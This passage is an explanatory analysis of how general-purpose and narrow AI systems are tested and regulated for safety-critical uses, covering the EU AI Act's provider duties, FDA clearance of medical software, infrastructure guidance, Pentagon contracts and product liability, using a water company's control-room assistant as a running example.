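The suggestion is plausible for a model with a narrow output. If the water company trained a detector to report only whether a filter was failing, it could count missed failures and false alarms. It would also know what data it had used, and nobody else could change the model. But it would need records of enough real failures, which a well-run plant may not have. A narrow product can also do badly in a new place, as Epic's sepsis model did.

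A deployer can gain part of the benefit of a narrow model by restricting the output of a general one. A large general-purpose model that may answer only "failing" or "not failing" is easier to test than a small one that writes paragraphs. A small language model is not necessarily narrow. Running it on the company's own computer solves the problem of unexpected updates, but it can still write any sentence, so its advice is no easier to check.

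Performance also matters, as the open-weight models' misses in the smaller Boston test showed. A model that is easy to assure but misses more failures could leave people less safe than a better-performing model with weaker documentation, especially if independent alarms limit the harm from the better model's mistakes. If two models perform about equally well, the company should prefer the one it can inspect, keep unchanged and test completely.

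The company could also divide the work between a narrow detector, which would monitor the filters and raise the alarm, and the language model, which would then look up the procedure for the fault. The language model might still suggest the wrong procedure, but if its output indicated that there was no fault, it would contradict an alarm the company had tested separately.

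## What regulators require, and who is responsible

The water company has good engineering reasons to test its control-room assistant and write a safety case. Whether it also has a legal duty to do so depends on the country, what the assistant does and, in the European Union, how the supplier describes the product. Most binding rules apply to a particular use, so the same model may need a regulator's clearance for one hospital job and no approval for another.

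### Models and systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, distinguishes a general-purpose model from an AI system, the finished tool that people use. According to the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the Act sets separate duties for each, which can fall on different companies.

EU law requires the supplier of a general AI model to document it and give companies that build on it enough information to understand what it can do. These duties do not require the supplier to test the model for a specific use, such as on a water company's alarms. The European Commission has been able to fine suppliers that don't comply since 2 August 2026, although suppliers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

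The duty to test a system for a particular job applies to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside assessment under EU safety law, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because an annex to the Act lists its use, such as ranking job applicants or protecting the water supply.

The Act requires the provider, the company legally responsible for a high-risk system, to manage the system's risks, write technical documentation and test the system before release. The tests must use measures and thresholds that the provider chose beforehand to suit the system's intended purpose. The Act does not set those thresholds, so the provider of an alarm assistant would have to decide how many missed faults are acceptable.

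In infrastructure, the provider also judges whether it has met the requirements. Of the uses listed in the annex, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can require an outside assessor. Authorities can investigate later, but the first critical review of the evidence may come only after an accident.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

A deployer normally has lighter duties than a provider, such as following the instructions and monitoring the system. It can take on the provider's duties without changing any software. Under Article 25 of the Act, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, this happens when a company does any of the following:

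- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system
- gives a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that licenses a general chat system and uses it to rank job applicants from their CVs. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk recruiting tool, even though it has only written prompts and has not changed the model.

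A new provider in this position needs information that only the original supplier has. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) strengthened the provider's right to that information. The supplier must now provide enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give technical access for testing. The supplier can be fined if it refuses.

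The supplier does not have to give any of this help, however, if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers therefore have a reason to forbid such uses, and a deployer that goes ahead anyway takes on the provider's duties without the supplier's information. Article 25 separately requires a written agreement on information and access between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components, including open-weight general-purpose models. It is unclear how such an agreement would work when the supplier's terms forbid the use.

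Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system is itself high-risk if its supplier presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the examples and sales material promote them. The supplier would then be the provider and have all of a provider's duties.

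If a supplier advertises its assistant for running waterworks, the supplier probably has to show that the assistant is safe for that use. If the supplier rules out that use everywhere it describes the product, the water company has to show this instead. The company should therefore read the supplier's advertising as carefully as the contract, and keep copies of both.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission published the draft for comment in May 2026. In its analysis *Intentionality Unlocked*, the democracy organisation EPD expected the final version by the end of the year. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

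### Gradual changes of purpose

Many organisations start using a general assistant for high-risk work without deciding to. Schnurr describes a company that licenses one for all its staff. The personnel department still ranks candidates by hand, but some employees ask the assistant to summarise CVs, and others ask it to compare candidates' skills and degrees. At some point the assistant is helping to choose who gets the job, but the Act does not make clear when.

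Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn a great many deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series in which the paper appeared, and companies like these would benefit from a high threshold, although the paper states that the views are the author's own. The difficulty is real regardless, because a general assistant that was never high-risk has no original provider assessment that a regulator could compare with today's use, as it could for a purpose-built product.

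Assistants that act by themselves make it harder to assign responsibility. An assistant with access to a company's systems might start sorting job applications as one step in a broader request, even though no one deployed it for recruitment. Schnurr considers Article 25 poorly suited to such cases because it depends on a person having changed the system's purpose.

Updates raise a similar problem. Whether a provider has to reassess a system after replacing its underlying model depends partly on whether the first assessment anticipated the change. Even an anticipated update can make another system less reliable. In another of Schnurr's examples, one hospital system scores patients' risk before surgery, and a second uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients, but the second was tested with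 the old scores, so its alarms may get worse even though it hasn't changed. Neither system has necessarily undergone a "substantial modification".

### Safety components in infrastructure

For power, water, gas, heating and road traffic, the main legal question is whether an AI system is a "safety component". The European Union's definition, adopted in July 2026, covers any component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. It excludes software used only for convenience, efficiency or assistance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

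The infrastructure category is also limited to operators that a government has designated as "critical entities" under a separate EU law, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary of the draft guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The same assistant could therefore be high-risk at a large waterworks but outside the category at a small one. Operators don't have to tell suppliers that they have been designated, so a supplier may have to infer it from a purchasing contract that requires high-risk compliance.

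The AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples on each side of the line:

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Detects anomalies to support decisions about load, grid stability or shutdown | Warns the control centre of a likely outage so that operators can take precautions |
| Water and gas | Predicts sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance, while separate safety systems keep working |
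| Transport | Translates in real time between a control centre and drivers | Analyses traffic without triggering any change to it |

The translation tool is the most relevant to language models. A driver who misunderstands the control centre can cause a crash, so translation can affect safety even though it is an ordinary use of a general model and few people would think of it as safety equipment.

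The two electricity examples are hard to tell apart, since in both a person receives a warning and decides what to do. The Commission excludes the second because the warning is one precaution among several and a false warning does not itself cause an outage. These reasons leave out missed warnings, which are a risk because operators who have relied on a tool for a year may have stopped looking for the signs themselves.

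The draft guidelines also exclude a system that forecasts imbalances on the grid. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect the grid's stability, but sees no direct link between the system and potential harm. This is hard to reconcile with the July amendment, under which a system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, even if it is only meant to assist. The draft came out two months before the amendment, so an operator whose tool resembles one of the excluded examples should not yet rely on that example.

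### Postponed dates

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union postponed them in July because technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready:

| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, including infrastructure and recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

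Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model, so a supplier that sells its first copy in November 2027 can keep selling that version without meeting the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed significantly.

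The exemption could last a long time for a conventional pump controller, which may run unchanged for 15 years. It may be much shorter for a product built on a language model, because suppliers retire models quickly. If replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change of design, most such products will lose the exemption within a year or two. Otherwise, a product could remain exempt even if its answers differ considerably from those it gave in 2027.

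### Medical software in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, according to what the maker intends them to do. Makers of most moderate-risk devices seek "clearance" by showing that the device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. The clearance covers only the stated use.

In January 2026, the company Aidoc announced FDA clearance for triage software built on CARE, its foundation model for medical images (Aidoc, 2026). The software flags urgent findings on CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis so that radiologists can read those scans first. The FDA cleared the software for 11 new findings, in addition to three the agency had cleared earlier.

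The FDA reviewed these findings in one submission, but Aidoc still needed evidence for each. Aidoc says the same model also supports products in development, including software that drafts radiology reports, and that it will bring each to market as the FDA clears it. Clearance for the 14 findings is not evidence that the model can draft reports safely, and it does not permit Aidoc to sell the model for that use.

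According to AuntMinnie's *Aidoc secures new FDA clearance for CT triage system*, a trade report that relies on the company's figures, the software flagged an average of 97% of scans with one of the 11 new findings and correctly did not flag 98% of scans without it. These strong results show that a maker can validate a broad model for many narrow jobs in a reasonable time, which is easier because each job has a yes-or-no answer.

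Results for each condition separately do not show how often the whole product raises a false alarm. If the software checks 1,000 scans that have none of the 11 conditions, and each check raises a false alarm on 2% of scans, about 200 scans will get at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent (1 − 0.98¹¹ ≈ 0.20). The true number would be lower if the same scans tend to set off several alarms, or if some checks do not apply to every scan. A hospital can measure it in a silent trial, but the clearance does not require one.

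Clearance can also bring financial benefits. AuntMinnie reports that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, will make additional payments for eligible hospital inpatients for three years starting in October 2026. These payments give other companies a reason to collect this kind of evidence instead of selling a general assistant with a disclaimer.

A medical device maker normally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety. A December 2022 law lets it avoid some of these submissions with a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission.

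Such a plan suits Aidoc because it controls its own model. Aidoc could specify, for example, that it will retrain the model on images from a new scanner and release the new version only if it still catches 97% of cases. The plan is less suitable for a company that builds on another supplier's language model, which can promise to rerun its tests when the supplier releases a new version but cannot say in advance what the supplier will change.

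### Decision support outside the device rules

Some medical software in the United States needs no clearance at all. Congress decided in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 that decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's notes or a treatment guideline.
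- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Aidoc's product fails the first condition because it analyzes CT scans. A language model that reads a doctor's notes and suggests a drug might meet all four, although the wrong drug could do as much harm as a missed finding on a scan. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify for the exemption.

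The fourth condition is the hardest for a language model to meet. A model can always write a reason for its suggestion, but that reason may not be how it reached the answer, and the sources it lists may not support that answer. Links to the guideline and the relevant lines of the record would help the doctor more than a written reason, because the doctor can read them directly.

The exemption depends on whether a professional is able to check the basis for a tool's recommendation. A busy doctor may not check it even when it is available, and nobody has to measure how often doctors do. There is still a good case for the exemption, because it lets clinics use reference tools that are better than nothing, such as Penda's in Nairobi, without years of paperwork. But a hospital should not assume that an exempt tool has been tested.

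### Power plants, waterworks and aircraft

CISA's December 2025 guidance on AI in industrial control systems is the most direct official advice for the water company. It asks operators to understand the risks of AI, decide whether a use is justified, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. Its warning against using language models for safety decisions is the most important part for the assistant.

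This guidance is advisory, and a company that ignores it breaks no law. It also leaves unclear what counts as a safety decision. If the assistant recommends keeping filter 3 running and the operator agrees within five seconds, the operator has formally made the decision. A company that takes the guidance seriously would treat the recommendation as part of the decision and either restrict it to approved procedures or test it with operators.

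The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses software only as part of a particular aircraft, so a supplier cannot get a language model approved for aircraft in general. The EU also leaves such decisions to aviation law. The AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to aircraft, but the European Commission must take them into account when it writes detailed aviation rules. In July, the EU extended this obligation to further parts of aviation law.

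Those provisions cover any AI that serves as a safety component. They do not ban general-purpose models from aircraft or set separate rules for them. A company that wanted to use one to advise pilots would have to meet the same kind of requirements as for other software. If the function was critical, these would include failure rates too low to establish by testing alone.

The EU now treats factory machinery in much the same way. By August 2028, the Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery rules that provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. Leaving the details to specialists makes sense because the people who certify aircraft or presses know the hazards. But the evidence a supplier prepares for one industry may not meet the requirements of another.

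### Commercial models at the Pentagon

The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, and armed forces largely set their own rules. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. DefenseScoop asked how the Pentagon had vetted the models for military work before signing the contracts (*Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*). An official replied that the department would assess opportunities and risks as part of prototyping and was applying "risk management practices throughout the technology lifecycle", but gave no further details.

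The department said it awarded the contracts to use the companies' technology and talent to develop AI agents for a variety of missions. Two months earlier, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered a staff cut of about half at the office that oversees realistic weapons testing. He argued that some of its work was redundant, went beyond what the law required and slowed the delivery of equipment to troops.

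Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told DefenseScoop that the cut signalled faster adoption without the rigorous processes in place since the 1980s. Based on the four companies' published results, she thought their models would probably not meet the usual thresholds for critical military work. She also thought proper testing takes longer than the contracts had allowed, and she wanted an independent assessment of the companies' claims.

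The Pentagon can reasonably defend buying access to a general model first, building a prototype, and then testing the prototype for its intended task. Khlaaf herself has argued that nobody can usefully evaluate a general model for every conceivable task, and in July 2025 the Pentagon had not yet chosen the tasks.

She replies that even experiments expose the military to leaks of secret data and to models that someone has tampered with. Errors in routine office work can also spread, for example when a faulty summary is used in an intelligence assessment that then informs a decision about a target.

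Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, took a position between the two. He was happy for staff to experiment with a model, but before they used it in operations he wanted both the company's tests and the government's own to give real confidence in it. He thought access to the models' weights would make a big difference because the government could then examine the models more thoroughly. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights.

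The dispute is therefore about how a prototype moves into operational use. A prototype will be hard to take away from planners who find it useful, and Shanahan suspected that people in the Pentagon were already using such models against the rules. Without revealing any mission, the department could answer much of the criticism by publishing who decides that a prototype is ready and on what kind of evidence.

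### Responsibility after an accident

Testing rules apply before anyone is hurt. If someone is hurt, courts decide who pays, and a company may be liable even if no regulator required it to test anything.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It is due to cover products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A court may presume the defect when the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, can count as the maker. A deployer that adapts a general system may therefore take on the supplier's responsibility, as it may under Article 25.

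In the United States, patients can sue doctors and hospitals for malpractice whether or not the software needed FDA clearance. A supplier's contract may limit what a hospital can recover from the supplier. The hospital should check for such limits before it signs, since a supplier's refusal to accept any liability for clinical use also suggests that it lacks confidence in the product.

### From drafting reports to recommending actions

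Suppose an organisation first uses a general-purpose model to draft routine reports, and a year later lets it recommend what staff should do. The model, the server and the users stay the same. The legal position changes in some places and not in others:

| Setting | Drafts reports | Recommends actions | Who has to produce the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU waterworks that is a designated critical entity | Normally not high-risk | High-risk from December 2027 if it acts as a safety component | The supplier if it promoted such uses, otherwise probably the waterworks |
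| US hospital, working from written notes | Normally outside the device rules | Needs clearance unless it meets the four conditions | The maker |
| US waterworks | Voluntary guidance | Voluntary guidance, with a strong warning about safety decisions | The operator, if it follows the guidance |
| Aircraft cockpit | Depends on whether the report affects the flight | Needs approval as part of an aircraft function | The company seeking approval |
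| Pentagon | Assessment during prototyping | Assessment during prototyping | The department, which has not explained how |

An operator who has been using the assistant to write up the night's alarms can start asking it for advice just by typing "what should I do about filter 3?", and nothing in the software marks the change. A regulator would probably not hear of it until something went wrong, and managers might not hear of it in the first months either.

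The waterworks could itself block requests for advice on what to do until someone has approved that use, or search the assistant's logs each month for requests outside the written intended use. If it finds that operators are already asking for advice, it should either validate that use or stop it. If it does neither and continues to treat the assistant as a tool that only drafts reports, the hazard will remain and the waterworks will quite possibly have a provider's legal duties.

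### Small deployers and gaps in the rules

People criticise rules like these for two opposite reasons: that they shut out small organisations, and that they leave dangerous uses untested.

The first complaint is partly about fixed costs. Suppose it costs €200,000 to validate and document an alarm assistant. A small waterworks that adapted its own model would pay all of that, while a supplier selling a finished product to 40 waterworks could spread the cost across them at €5,000 each. Strict rules therefore push small deployers towards finished products, even when they could adapt a general model themselves for a few hundred euros.

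Many of them would lose little by that, because a finished product comes with evidence that a small team could not have produced, as Aidoc's does. The waterworks would need only a local check. But suppliers will serve the largest markets first, and may never build a product for a rare language or an unusual treatment plant. More organisations will also come to depend on the same few suppliers.

The European Union lets small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form for technical documentation and scale their quality management to their size. They also get priority in any scheme that the EU's AI Office sets up for testing systems under official supervision. Operators that are not designated critical entities fall outside the infrastructure category. These measures reduce paperwork, but a convincing test still needs just as many urgent messages or failed filters.

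The second complaint is stronger at present. The EU's duties for high-risk systems start a year from now at the earliest, and many existing systems will be exempt. A small waterworks may never be covered, although unsafe water would harm its customers too. In the United States, guidance for industrial operators is voluntary, and some AI systems can give medical advice without clearance.

A use that the rules don't cover is not necessarily dangerous. Many undesignated waterworks have old-fashioned alarms and automatic shutdowns that would limit the harm from bad advice, and other laws on water quality and workplace safety still apply. But where these protections are weak, the decision to require evidence should depend more on how many people could be hurt than on the operator's official status.

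Both complaints would be weaker if suppliers had to share more of what they know. The small waterworks lacks the supplier's test results and list of known failures, which is largely why it struggles to comply and why it cannot judge the risk when no rule applies. The EU's new duty to disclose limitations is a sensible remedy, but the exception for suppliers that forbid high-risk uses weakens it. Lawmakers could narrow the exception so that a supplier may still refuse to support such a use but must tell every business customer about failures that could injure someone. This would add little work for the supplier, since it has already found those failures.
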